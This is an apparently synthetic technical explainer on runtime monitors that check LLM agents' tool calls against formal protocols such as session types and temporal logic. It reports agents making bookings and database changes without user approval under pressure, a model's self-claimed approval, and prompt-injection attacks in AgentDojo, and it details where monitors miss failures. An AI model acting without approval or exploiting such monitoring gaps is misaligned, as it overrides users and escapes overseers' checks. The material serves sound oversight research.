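# Runtime monitoring of language model agents against formal communication protocols

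## Agents, protocols and runtime checking

Runtime monitoring against a formal protocol checks the behaviour of a language model agent while it works. An agent is a language model together with the program that calls it, runs the tools it selects and returns their results. Agents exchange messages with users, software services and sometimes one another, and in many of these exchanges the order matters. For example, a travel assistant should have the customer's approval before it buys a ticket. A formal protocol specifies the permitted order exactly, and a separate program called a monitor reads the exchange as it happens and reports the first step that breaks that order. Engineers developed the technique before language models existed, for distributed software, where a program often has to interact with others whose code its developers cannot inspect.

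### One turn of the agent loop

A language model only produces output, and the rest of an agent is ordinary code running in a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop for Claude models. The client, the part of the host program that communicates with the model, sends a request containing the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each tool has a name and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments it takes. The model responds with text, tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request, with a name and arguments, for the host program to run a function such as a database query. The program runs the function and includes the result in its next request, along with all the earlier messages. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool, or when something else stops it, such as a length limit. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same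 cycle, so a monitor built around it need not depend on one vendor.

An agent's tool calls are a natural place to monitor it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, observe that an agent's reasoning takes external effect only through its tool calls, and they place their monitor, ContrAgent, at that interface. For example, a model may write at length about booking a flight, but no payment is made until the host program runs the booking function.

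### What the message standards cover

Two open standards govern much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages and operations an application uses to find and call tools on a server. Agent2Agent (A2A) defines how one agent delegates a task to another and follows the task's progress.

Under MCP, a tool call is a request with an identifier, a method name and parameters, and the specification fixes the form of each. MCP has been stateless by design since the version of 28 July 2026. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server processes each request independently and should infer nothing from earlier ones, even on the same connection. A request to book a seat therefore has the same form whether or not the customer has agreed to it. In its release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project leaves continuity to the application.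 A server that needs to carry state between calls can issue an explicit handle, which the model passes back as an argument. A server can also respond to a call by asking for further input, such as confirmation from the user. Developers of a booking server could use either feature to build an approval step, but the standard does not require one.

A2A does enforce some order, but only on its own objects. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that every task moves through a fixed set of states, such as submitted, working and completed, and that a message to a finished task produces an error. One state is for tasks waiting for input, but A2A does not require a booking task to pass through it and accepts one that goes straight from submitted to completed. A monitor needs a formal description of the sequences of events that a particular application allows, and neither standard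 is one, despite having "protocol" in its name.

### A flight booking

The documentation for *llmcontract*, an open-source agent monitor on PyPI, includes a small protocol for booking a flight. The agent searches for flights, receives the results and presents the options to the user. It books a flight only after the user approves it, and the exchange ends when the airline's confirmation arrives.

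Suppose a user asks for a flight to Rome. The agent calls the search tool with the right city and date, and the tool returns three flights. The model's next response summarizes them and includes a call to book the cheapest. The host program runs the call, and the airline's server finds a seat, charges the card and returns a booking reference. The user never approved the booking, but each message is valid on its own. The arguments fit the schemas, the flight exists at the stated price, and the server correctly reports that the booking succeeded.

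Ordinary tests of software services pass such a run. The Nordic APIs conference talk *Beyond Status Codes* describes the same gap for an agent that issues a refund without first verifying the customer's identity, while every call returns a success code. The usual tools for building agents don't close this gap either. The developer of llmcontract complains in a forum post, *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, that the popular LangChain framework lets programmers specify which tools an agent has, but not the order of the calls or what else must happen between them.

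A monitor for the booking protocol would process the run as follows.

| Event in the run | Event label | What the protocol allows at this point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the search tool | SearchFlights | SearchFlights | allowed |
| Three flights returned | FlightResults | FlightResults | allowed |
| Summary of the flights shown to the user | PresentOptions | PresentOptions | allowed |
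| Call to the booking tool | BookFlight | UserApproval | violation |

The first column lists events. An event is one observed step of the interaction, such as a search for a particular city at a particular moment. Nobody can list every possible search in advance, so protocols use event labels, which are symbols from a small fixed vocabulary. The function that assigns labels to events is called the labeler. The distinction between events and labels predates language models. *Agent Interaction Protocols*, by Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues, separates events from event types and defines a function that decides whether an event matches a type. For example, a request to reserve a book matches the same type whether it is sent by email or WhatsApp. A labeler may also discard events the monitor does not need, such as the user's opening request for a flight to Rome, which has no label in the booking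 protocol.

The ordered sequence of events in one run, or of their labels, is the trace. The booking protocol allows exactly one complete trace, the six labels in order:

SearchFlights, FlightResults, PresentOptions, UserApproval, BookFlight, BookingConfirmation.

During a run, the monitor has only the labels so far, so it tests whether they form a prefix of some complete trace that the protocol allows. Here there are seven such prefixes, counting the empty one and the full sequence. The bad run passes this test for three steps and fails at the fourth, because no allowed trace begins with a search, results, options and a booking. The protocol is very strict. A user who asks for a second search after seeing the options would also break it, and a protocol for real use needs to allow choices and repetition.

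The monitor can make this test without rereading the whole trace at each step. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines a monitor as a set of states, including an initial state, and two functions. The first takes the current state and the next label and returns a new state. The second maps a state to a verdict, or to no verdict. In the booking example, the state only needs to record how many of the six steps have taken place. After three steps, the only acceptable label is UserApproval.

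A monitor's verdict is one of three: allowed, violation, or not decidable yet. "Allowed" means only that nothing has gone wrong so far. Some rules require a later event, and for those Xiao and colleagues distinguish permanent verdicts from ones that the rest of the run can still change. If the agent has sent a booking and no confirmation has arrived, the trace is incomplete, but the confirmation may come with the next message. The trace becomes a violation only if the session closes without it. A monitor may also lack the information to decide, for example when the labeler cannot determine whether a user's reply is an approval.

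Labels also omit details that matter. If the user approves the morning flight and the agent books the evening one, the six labels are still in the correct order and the monitor reports no violation. Ancona and colleagues find the same problem in their book-order example, where a protocol without variables cannot require that the person who receives one message be the person who sends the next. Ferrando therefore requires that each approval be tied to the particular task it was given for, since otherwise approval for one task can be accepted as approval for another.

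### Why the check happens at run time

Ideally, we would know before deployment that an agent can never book without approval. Ordinary programs can often be checked this way. A type checker reads the source code before the program runs and rejects code that could misuse a value or, with suitable types, send messages in the wrong order. A type checker can also examine an agent's host program, but the model's output determines the next tool call. That output is computed from numerical weights, and usually sampled, so there is no source code for the decision. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, a paper on combining language models with runtime verification, Ferrando (2025) adds that developers continually update the models, so a proof about one version might not carry over to the next, and concludes that formal verification before deployment is impractical. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using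 LLM Agents* (2026) defines the task of runtime verification as monitoring a trace against a specification of how events may follow one another in time. This proves nothing about runs that have not happened, but it does not require access to the model's internals.

The usual alternative is to write the rule into the prompt. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) measured how well this works using τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer talking to an airline's service agent. The airline's policy, which is in the agent's prompt, requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers not to say yes the first time the agent asks for confirmation, but to tell it to get on with the job. They say yes only if the agent asks again. An agent that follows the policy can still complete every task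 by asking twice.

Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, made no unconfirmed changes in the 50 tasks with cooperative customers, but made them in 29 of 128 runs with impatient ones. OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 made them in 13 of 50 tasks. In one of these tasks, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and told the agent to stop asking when it summarized the change. The agent then made a new booking that the customer had not requested.

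These rates do not show how often real customers would provoke the fault, since Sikaroudi designed the pressure to provoke it. The definition of consent is also crude, since it requires only "yes" or a close variant in the customer's latest message. But Sikaroudi read the messages behind 49 of the flagged changes, and in all but two the customer had plainly confirmed nothing. The experiment does establish that agents can follow the same instruction in a prompt in every run under one condition and break it in about a quarter of runs under another. Tests of the outcome would have missed much of this. In the first series with Haiku and impatient customers, τ-bench gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks in which the agent had broken the rule, because the database ended up in the correct state.

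A developer might instead put the approval check inside the booking function. That can work, but the function then has to record what happened earlier in the conversation, which makes it a small monitor for a single rule. It also needs a trustworthy source for that record. Evidence of approval has to come from the user's side of the exchange, so the function cannot rely on an argument, filled in by the model, stating that the user has agreed. Ferrando insists that a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval.

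### Where the idea comes from

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which largely autonomous programs coordinate by sending messages, wrote interaction protocols long before any of those programs contained a language model. Ancona and colleagues note that such protocols are called choreographies in work on web services and global types in the theory of session types. They were interested in monitoring agents that already exist as black boxes with their own goals. Their monitor watches the messages without interfering.

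Session types brought protocols into programming languages. A session type describes a protocol from one participant's point of view, as sends, receives, choices and repetition. In the original theory, a type checker compared each program with its type before anything ran. This approach suited industrial systems poorly. In *Practical interruptible conversations*, Demangeon, Honda and colleagues explain that they moved the check to run time because their partners worked in languages such as Python, which are poorly suited to such static checks, and relied on third-party components whose source code was not available. They gave each participant a monitor, which protects the participant from faulty messages and the rest of the network from a faulty participant, and built the result into the software platform of a large network of ocean sensors. Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas developed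 a theory of such monitors in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and in Practice* (2021), and llmcontract applies that theory to agents.

RV4Chatbot, a runtime verification framework for chatbots, came next, and by the autumn of 2026 there were several systems for language model agents. Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, uses a related idea called typestate, in which an object's state determines which operations are available. The library offers the model only the tools the protocol allows at that moment. Ferrando's AgenticRV connects different kinds of monitors to the same agent.

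In the ocean sensor protocols of Demangeon and colleagues, every message carries the name of its operation, such as "start" or "pause", so the monitor can read the label directly. A travel assistant's tool calls are also labelled, since the call to book a flight contains the name of the booking tool. But the user's approval may arrive as "fine, the early one then", which doesn't name an operation.

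## How a written protocol becomes a monitor

Suppose for now that every event is already labeled correctly, including the user's offhand approval. A developer still has to write the protocol in a notation with an exact meaning, so that a program can turn it into a monitor. Developers of agent monitors have mainly used two kinds of notation. A session type specifies a whole conversation, message by message. A temporal logic formula states one rule about order, such as "no booking before approval", and leaves the rest of the conversation unconstrained.

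### The booking protocol as a session type

The llmcontract documentation on PyPI defines a small notation for session types. Everything in it describes the exchange from the agent's side.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `!label` | the agent sends a message with this label |
| `?label` | the agent receives a message with this label |
| `!{a, b}` | internal choice: the agent sends one of these messages and chooses which |
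| `?{a, b}` | external choice: the agent receives one of these messages and the other side chooses which |
| `.` | sequence: the part on the left, then the part on the right |
| `rec X. ... X` | repetition: on reaching the second X, the protocol returns to the first |
| `end` | the session is over |

The documentation misleadingly describes external choice as "receiver chooses". The agent is the receiver here, and it has no control over which message arrives.

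In this notation the booking protocol is a single line:

`!SearchFlights.?FlightResults.!PresentOptions.?UserApproval.!BookFlight.?BookingConfirmation.end`

The agent sends searches and bookings to the airline's server and sends the options to the user, but the notation does not record the recipient of each message. The protocol is a binary session type, with the agent on one side and everything else on the other. Protocols that name three or more participants need an extra step, called projection, to derive each participant's own protocol.

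The library compiles the line into a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with transitions between them. Someone doing this by hand would put one state before each message and one at the end. Each transition's key pairs a direction with a label.

| State | Transition out of it | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | send, SearchFlights | 1 |
| 1 | receive, FlightResults | 2 |
| 2 | send, PresentOptions | 3 |
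| 3 | receive, UserApproval | 4 |
| 4 | send, BookFlight | 5 |
| 5 | receive, BookingConfirmation | 6 |
| 6 | none (the session is complete) | |

The monitor starts in state 0. For each event, the host program, or a wrapper from the library, gives the monitor a direction and a label. The monitor looks for that pair among the transitions out of its current state. If the pair is there, the monitor moves to the next state and returns Ok. If not, it returns Violation, along with the pair it received and the ones it could have accepted. It then halts and returns Blocked for every later event. (The library has a further result for events that a labeler cannot identify.)

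| Step | Run with approval | Result | Run without approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `!SearchFlights` | Ok | `!SearchFlights` | Ok |
| 2 | `?FlightResults` | Ok | `?FlightResults` | Ok |
| 3 | `!PresentOptions` | Ok | `!PresentOptions` | Ok |
| 4 | `?UserApproval` | Ok | `!BookFlight` | Violation: expected `?UserApproval`, got `!BookFlight` |
| 5 | `!BookFlight` | Ok | `?BookingConfirmation` | Blocked |
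| 6 | `?BookingConfirmation` | Ok, session complete | | |

"Blocked" describes only the monitor. Unless the host program acts on the violation at step 4, the airline will still charge the card and send its confirmation.

The direction is part of the key, so `!UserApproval` and `?UserApproval` are different events. Suppose the model writes that the user has approved, and a labeler labels this message UserApproval. The message comes from the agent, so it counts as a send, and state 3 has no transition for it. If the direction is recorded correctly, the automaton enforces Ferrando's principle that a model's claim that the user approved is not evidence of approval.

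A more practical protocol would let the user ask for another search or turn the options down:

`rec S.!SearchFlights.?FlightResults.!PresentOptions.?{UserApproval.!BookFlight.?BookingConfirmation.end, NewSearch.S, Decline.end}`

The automaton for this protocol has the same seven states. State 3 now has three transitions, which lead to state 4 on an approval, back to state 0 on a request for a new search, and to state 6 on a refusal. The protocol allows infinitely many traces, since the user can ask for any number of searches, but the monitor still needs to store only its current state.

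### What such a monitor can detect

In *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice*, Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021) worked out how far a monitor can replace a type checker. Their monitor sits between a program and its environment and forwards messages in both directions, but it cannot read the program's code. A type checker can read the code and decide whether the program has the required session type, so they measure the monitor's verdicts against that decision.

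A monitor is sound if it rejects only programs that do not have the type. It is complete if, for every program that does not have the type, there is at least one run in which the monitor rejects it. A complete monitor may still let a faulty program pass in all but one of its runs.

Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that the monitors they generate from session types are sound, and that in this model no monitor can be both sound and complete for any session type except `end`. Some types, such as the booking protocol's, begin with a send. A program that does nothing does not have such a type, so a complete monitor must reject it in some run. But the program sends nothing, so the monitor must reject it without any evidence from the program. The monitor could then also reject a correct program that had not yet sent its first message, which makes the monitor unsound.

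Types that begin with a receive have a similar problem. An agent might be able to handle an approval and a request for a new search, but have no code for a refusal. Any run in which it receives no refusal is also a possible run of a correct agent, so a monitor that rejected the faulty agent on that run would have to reject the correct one too.

A timeout does not solve this. At any given moment, an agent that has received approval and will never book looks the same as one that is about to book. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues point out that a monitor that times out will sometimes reject a correct program. This matters for agents because a model's response can take from a second to several minutes.

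A weaker form of completeness does hold. If a program does not have the type, and all of its code can run, then the program causes the session to get stuck in at least one run. The monitor reports this as a violation only when the program sends a message with the wrong label or the wrong type of data. It reports nothing if the program stops early or waits for a message when it should be sending one. An implementation could detect some of these failures with extra signals, such as a notice that the program has crashed or that the session has ended. Detecting others would require access to the program's code.

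The unapproved booking is one of the failures that the formal model does not report. Once the agent has presented the options, the generated monitor waits for a message from the environment and accepts nothing from the agent until one arrives. The attempted booking would never reach the airline, but the monitor would give no verdict and the session would hang. The llmcontract library is based on this model but does report the violation, because the host program passes it every attempted send. The extra verdict is justified as long as events reach the monitor in the order they happened, since a program that sends when its type calls for a receive does not have that type. If the approval arrived before the agent tried to book but reached the monitor only afterwards, the verdict would be a false alarm.

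The direction of a wrong message also determines who is to blame, and the model has separate rejection verdicts for the program and its environment. The agent is at fault if it opens the session with a booking, and the environment is at fault if the airline's server responds to a booking with another list of flights. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that when a correct program gets stuck before finishing, the verdict is always against the environment. This lets someone debugging an agent tell a broken tool from a misbehaving model.

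However, a monitor can assign blame unfairly if the protocol omits a legitimate reply. The strict booking protocol accepts only an approval after the options, so a user who declines violates it. The external choice therefore needs to include every legitimate reply.

Session types in the theory can also carry data, and an extension adds assertions about that data. In one example, a client logs in with a username and password, and the token that the server returns must be valid for that username. Assertions would also help where the user approves the morning flight and the agent books the evening one. The approval would carry a flight number, and an assertion on the booking would require the same number.

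Assertions weaken the theory somewhat. The monitor's original verdicts remain sound, but it can now also reject a correctly typed program for breaking an assertion. The weaker form of completeness no longer holds, because someone might write an assertion that no message can satisfy. Every run could then end with a verdict against the environment, hiding the program's own faults. llmcontract's one-line notation has no assertions, but its LangChain module lets a developer attach a check to each transition. The documentation recommends that module only for protocols without choice or repetition.

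### Stating a single rule in temporal logic

A session type has to describe the entire conversation, even when the policy behind it is one sentence. If the agent checks the weather in Rome before presenting the flights, and the labeler has a label for weather checks, the agent violates the booking protocol. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, allows each rule to be written separately.

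An LTL formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each step. Here the event labels can serve as propositions, so that "BookFlight" is true at a step if the event there has that label. The usual connectives (and, or, not, implies) combine propositions, and temporal operators relate one step to others:

- "always A" is true if A holds now and at every later step.
- "eventually A" is true if A holds now or at some later step.
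- "A until B" is true if B holds now or at some later step, and A holds at every step before that.
- "once A" is true if A holds now or held at some earlier step. This is a past operator, which some versions of the logic leave out.

With the past operator, "no booking before approval" becomes:

`always (BookFlight implies once UserApproval)`

Without it, the nearest formula is:

`(not BookFlight) until UserApproval`

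The two formulas differ only in that "until" requires the approval to come eventually, so a user who looks at the options and closes the window would cause a violation. Many versions of LTL therefore include a "weak until", which drops that requirement. Using it makes the two formulas equivalent.

Both formulas, however, let the agent make any number of bookings after one approval. To require a new approval for each booking, the formula has to restart the rule after every booking. The session type needs no such addition, because it allows a booking at only one point, after an approval.

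### Rewriting the formula after each event

A program can compile an LTL formula into an automaton, much as llmcontract compiles a session type. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a different method for agents, called formula progression. After each event, their monitor rewrites the formula into a new one that states what the rest of the trace has to satisfy. The main rules are these:

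- A label becomes True if the event has that label and False if it does not.
- "always A" becomes "(A rewritten) and always A".
- "eventually A" becomes "(A rewritten) or eventually A".
- "A until B" becomes "(B rewritten) or ((A rewritten) and (A until B))". The same rule works for weak until.

The monitor then simplifies the result, for example by replacing "False or A" with A. Let R stand for the rule `(not BookFlight) weak-until UserApproval`. In the run without approval, the third and fourth events have the following effect.

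| Event | R after rewriting | R after simplifying |
|---|---|---|
| PresentOptions | False or ((not False) and R) | R |
| BookFlight | False or ((not True) and R) | False |

Presenting the options leaves rule R unchanged. The booking reduces it to False, which no later event can satisfy, so the monitor reports a violation. If the user had approved instead, R would have become True and the monitor could have dropped it.

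A rule can also grow temporarily. Let C stand for `always (BookFlight implies eventually BookingConfirmation)`. When the agent books a flight, C becomes `(eventually BookingConfirmation) and C`. The first part means that a confirmation is still required. When the confirmation arrives, that part becomes True and only C remains.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that automata are more common in runtime monitoring, but they prefer progression for agents because the remaining formula stays readable. The monitor can therefore report which rule the agent broke, or insert the outstanding part into the model's prompt as a reminder. A developer can also add or remove a rule without recompiling anything. Xiao and colleagues define the rules of their monitor ContrAgent through automata, but they also run them by progression. Each rewritten formula serves as an automaton state, and the work per event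 does not increase with the length of the run.

Alamdari and colleagues also tested having a second language model read the log and apply the rule, without using the logic. They found that language models apply such rules less accurately as the relevant events lie further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grows. In their design, a language model may assign the labels, but ordinary code does the rewriting.

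Alamdari and colleagues prove that a verdict from progression is correct if the labeler is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a wrong label or misses a relevant one. This condition is hard to meet when the labels come from conversation. Even with perfect labels, a verdict can come late. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation after every booking, and another forbids a confirmation once the user has cancelled. If the user cancels while a booking is pending, the remaining formula contains both "eventually BookingConfirmation" and "always not BookingConfirmation". No continuation can satisfy both, but events other than a confirmation leave the formula unchanged, so they never simplify it to False. Alamdari and colleagues cite Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone's view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications.

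### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

LTL formulas are normally interpreted over infinite sequences, but a monitor only ever has the finite beginning of one. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use a three-valued version of the logic. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula and "violated" if every possible continuation violates it. If some continuations satisfy it and others violate it, the formula is neither satisfied nor violated yet.

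The confirmation rule C remains undecided throughout the session. A missing confirmation may still arrive, and even when every booking has been confirmed, the agent might make another that nobody confirms.

A bad prefix is the start of a run that breaks a rule no matter how the run continues. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses bad prefixes to decide which rules a monitor can enforce during a run. "No booking before approval" has bad prefixes, such as a search followed directly by a booking. "A confirmation must eventually follow" has none, so the system defers such rules until the run is over. Adding a deadline of three steps would give this rule bad prefixes, because a run that goes three steps without a confirmation has already broken it.

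With only three verdicts, a monitor also can't distinguish between two undecided cases that differ when a session is about to close. Under rule C, nothing is outstanding before a booking, but afterwards the agent is waiting for a confirmation. Xiao and colleagues therefore use four verdicts, splitting the undecided case by what the result would be if the session ended at that moment.

| Latest event | No booking before approval | A confirmation follows each booking |
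|---|---|---|
| PresentOptions | true for now | true for now |
| UserApproval | permanently true | true for now |
| BookFlight | permanently true | false for now |
| BookingConfirmation | permanently true | true for now |

When the session ends, the provisional verdicts become final. A session automaton makes the same distinction through its states. If the session ends in state 5, every event was allowed but the trace is incomplete. llmcontract doesn't report this as a violation, so the host program has to check whether the monitor has reached a final state.

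Permanent verdicts are a problem when labels are unreliable, because one wrong label can mark a whole run as a violation. One algorithm in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* restores the original formula after each final verdict and continues monitoring. This also lets the monitor count repeated violations, which llmcontract's monitor cannot do because it halts at the first.

### Contracts with assumptions

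ContrAgent combines two temporal formulas into an assume-guarantee contract, an idea from the design of engineered systems. The assumption is what the agent's environment must provide, and the guarantee is what the agent must do in return. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

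During a run, a contract is idle if its assumption has permanently failed. It is failed if its guarantee has permanently failed and its assumption has not. Otherwise it is active, even if the agent still has an obligation to meet. These values separate the agent's faults from those of its environment, as the two rejection verdicts for session types do. But a session monitor assigns blame by the direction of a message, while whoever writes a contract decides explicitly what each side owes the other.

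Contracts can also include numbers. Xiao and colleagues describe a guarantee that requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and caps each refund at $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50, the contract fails before the refund goes through. ContrAgent first compares the amount with the limit and passes only the result, true or false, to the automaton, so the automaton doesn't need a state for every amount. Running totals and call counts work the same way, with counters stored outside the automaton.

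Separate rules can contradict each other. One contract might allow at most five calls to a tool while another requires more than seven. ContrAgent tests whether all its contracts can be satisfied together and reports the smallest conflicting sets.

### What each language can express

AgentLTL uses a more expressive logic. Its trace is a list of tool calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. Rules can refer to any of these, and to the number of calls. They can also contain variables that range over values found in the trace. A rule can require, for example, that every number returned by one tool is passed to another, or that every file path in the agent's final answer appeared in some tool's output. A fixed list of labels could not express these rules, because the numbers and paths are unknown until the agent runs.

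Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and calculate a compliance score:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

This kind of score gives partial credit, so it can serve as a reward in training. After a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with a reward based mainly on compliance, its accuracy on held-out task patterns rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 points.

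AgentLTL's predicate Before(a, b) compares only the first call to each tool and is false if either tool is never called. A rule that uses it to require approval before booking would accept a second booking made without approval, and would reject a run in which the user declined and the agent correctly booked nothing. The language also has no built-in event for a user's message, so a developer would have to route approvals through a tool call or write a custom predicate.

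Time and identity come together in metric first-order temporal logic, the language used in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. "First-order" means that formulas can have variables for things such as payees or flights. "Metric" means that temporal operators can have time limits. A rule that each booking needs an approval for the same flight within the previous 24 hours would be:

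`always, for every flight f: BookFlight(f) implies once[0,24] UserApproval(f)`

MonPoly, an existing monitor, can check formulas of this type. The paper tests a similar rule, which allows a data export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. In the test log, the user consents at hour 0, so an export at hour 12 passes and one at hour 48 is a violation. After the user consents again at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes. The authors wrote this log themselves, so the test shows what the language can express but doesn't measure how often agents break such rules.

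They did test identity on real recordings, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. In its banking tasks, a rule against any transfer without approval flagged 79.2% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 44% of harmless runs. A second rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. It flagged 70% of the attacks and 24% of harmless runs, though there were only 25 harmless runs for this model. Across 700 harmless banking runs from all the recorded models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms, and by construction it could not add any.

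The languages compare as follows.

| Language | What it expresses well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain session type (llmcontract) | the full order of a conversation, with choices, loops and blame | amounts, identities, deadlines |
| Session type with assertions | the same, plus conditions on the data in messages | deadlines, and some of the theory's guarantees |
| LTL | single rules about order | amounts, identities, clock time |
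| ContrAgent's contracts | rules about order with numeric limits and stated assumptions | variables that range over arbitrary data |
| AgentLTL | order, arguments, results and counts of tool calls, and limits in steps | clock time and user messages, without custom code |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | rules such as "approval for this payee within 24 hours" | a compact way to write a whole conversation |

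For a fixed procedure such as a booking or an identity check, a session type is probably better than a set of temporal rules, because it is short and excludes mistakes its author did not think of. An open-ended assistant can do its work in too many acceptable orders to list, so a few temporal rules about its riskiest actions are more realistic.

More expressive rules also need more informative traces. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* examines three public collections of recorded agent runs and finds no timestamps in any of them. Explicit approvals appear in none of AgentDojo's 6,899 runs with GPT-4o and in under 2% of the runs in the other two collections. On such data, the rule "no risky action without earlier approval" amounts to "no risky action", which a list of forbidden tools could enforce just as well. AgentDojo's users send one message at the start and get no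 later turn to approve anything, so better record-keeping would not help there. The airline and shop customers in τ-bench do get such turns, and in 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs the user gives explicit permission before the agent changes the database. This permission always comes in an ordinary chat message, so a monitor that observes only tool calls would miss all of these approvals.

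## Where the events are observed

A monitor that checks for approval needs events from more places than the tool calls. A developer can collect events around each call to the model, around each tool, through hooks in an agent framework, or on the connection to other services. Some events, such as a click on an "approve" button, pass through none of these points, so the host program has to report them.

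### Wrappers for the model and the tools

The llmcontract documentation on PyPI describes a client wrapper and a tool wrapper. The client wrapper replaces the function that calls the model. It reports a send event, `!Request`, before each call and a receive event afterwards, either `?ToolCall` if the response contains tool calls or `?FinalAnswer` if it doesn't. The developer supplies a short function that converts the vendor's response format into the library's own, so the wrapper works with any vendor.

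The documentation uses this wrapper with a protocol for the agent loop itself:

`rec Loop.!Request.?{ToolCall.!ToolResult.Loop, FinalAnswer.end}`

A monitor for this protocol can detect a host program that sends its next request without the tool's result, but it cannot detect an unapproved booking because searches and bookings have the same label.

The tool wrapper runs the tools that the model requests. It reports a receive event when the model requests a tool and a send event when it returns the result.

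### Whose sends and receives

A tool call is a receive in the tool wrapper but a send in the booking protocol, where it appears as `!BookFlight`. Both labels are correct because they describe different endpoints. The host program receives the call from the model, and the agent as a whole (the model plus the host program) sends it to the airline.

| What happens | Host program's exchange with the model | Agent's exchange with the outside world |
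|---|---|---|
| The host program sends the conversation to the model | `!Request` | no event |
| The model responds with a call to the booking tool | `?ToolCall` | no event |
| The host program runs the booking tool | no event | `!BookFlight` |
| The airline confirms the booking | no event | `?BookingConfirmation` |
| The host program returns the result to the model | `!ToolResult` | no event |

An airline that monitors its own server has a third point of view, in which the booking call is a receive again.

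Suppose a developer combines the booking protocol with the tool wrapper, and the agent correctly begins by searching for flights. The protocol's first transition is a send, but the wrapper reports a receive, so the monitor returns a violation on the first event even if the labels match.

Counting one call at both wrappers causes a different false violation. With the loop protocol and a shared monitor, the events are as follows.

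| Reported by | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| client wrapper | `!Request` | Ok |
| client wrapper | `?ToolCall` | Ok |
| tool wrapper | a second receive, for the same call | Violation: expected `!ToolResult` |

The documentation presents the two wrappers as a pair that share a monitor, but its complete agent loop example leaves out the tool wrapper. In that example, the client wrapper reports the tool call, then the loop runs the tool directly and reports only `!ToolResult`.

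This example also has a counting problem when a model requests two searches in one response. The client wrapper reports a single `?ToolCall` for the response, but the loop reports a `!ToolResult` for each search. The protocol requires a new request after the first result, so the second result is a violation. Reporting one `!ToolResult` when all the results are ready would fix this.

A developer can avoid these errors by choosing an endpoint first, writing the protocol from its side, and having only one piece of code report each event. The simplest way to check both the loop and the booking is to run two monitors, each with its own protocol and events.

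### Hooks in an agent framework

A framework such as LangChain runs the agent loop itself, so a developer attaches a monitor through hooks, which are points where the framework runs additional code. LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists six hooks. Two run once per invocation, one before the agent starts and one after it finishes. Another two run before and after each model call. The last two wrap each model call and each tool call. Code in a wrapping hook can run the call once, skip it and return a cached answer, or repeat it after an error.

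llmcontract's LangChain module uses the hook that wraps tool calls. It reports a send when a tool starts and a receive when the tool returns, which is the agent's point of view and therefore fits the booking protocol.

When several components wrap the same call, they nest, with the first in the list outermost. Suppose one of them repeats a booking after a network error. A monitor outside that component receives one `!BookFlight` event however many times the tool runs. If the first attempt reached the airline but the response was lost, the user could end up with two tickets while the trace shows one booking. A monitor inside the retry component receives an event for each attempt, and the second violates the strict booking protocol.

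LangChain advises developers to put critical middleware first, which makes it outermost. A monitor of external effects is probably better placed innermost, because other components can change a call's arguments or answer it from a cache. In that position, the monitor receives only the calls that reach the tool, in their final form.

### Proxies for MCP and A2A traffic

A proxy sits between a client and another service and forwards messages between them. Ferrando's AgenticRV includes one for each of the two message standards, MCP and A2A. The MCP proxy covers the start of a session, tool calls and requests to read data. The A2A proxy covers the discovery of other agents, messages to them, and operations on tasks, including status updates and cancellation.

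Ferrando tested the MCP and A2A proxies with controlled connections on one machine. The MCP proxy let a harmless echo call through and stopped a call to a tool named `delete_records` before the server's function ran. The A2A proxy forwarded one message and stopped another before it left the client.

A proxy observes only the traffic that passes through it. When the host program runs a tool as a local function, there are no MCP messages for the proxy to observe. Under A2A, a travel assistant might delegate a booking to an airline's agent. The proxy can report the request and the later completion notice, but it can neither observe nor stop the call that charges the card, because that call happens inside the airline's system.

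### Events outside every wrapper

Two of the six events in the booking protocol, PresentOptions and UserApproval, are not tool calls. The model may write a summary of the flights, but the user sees it only when the host program displays it. A click on "approve" reaches the host program through its web interface, without passing through the model or a tool.

For such events, the later llmcontract documentation on PyPI describes a function that the host program calls with a label, a direction and any further details. The developer must put this call in the right place. If the code for the "approve" button never reports the click, the monitor treats an approved booking as a violation. If the code reports an approval when it displays the button, the monitor accepts a booking the user never approved.

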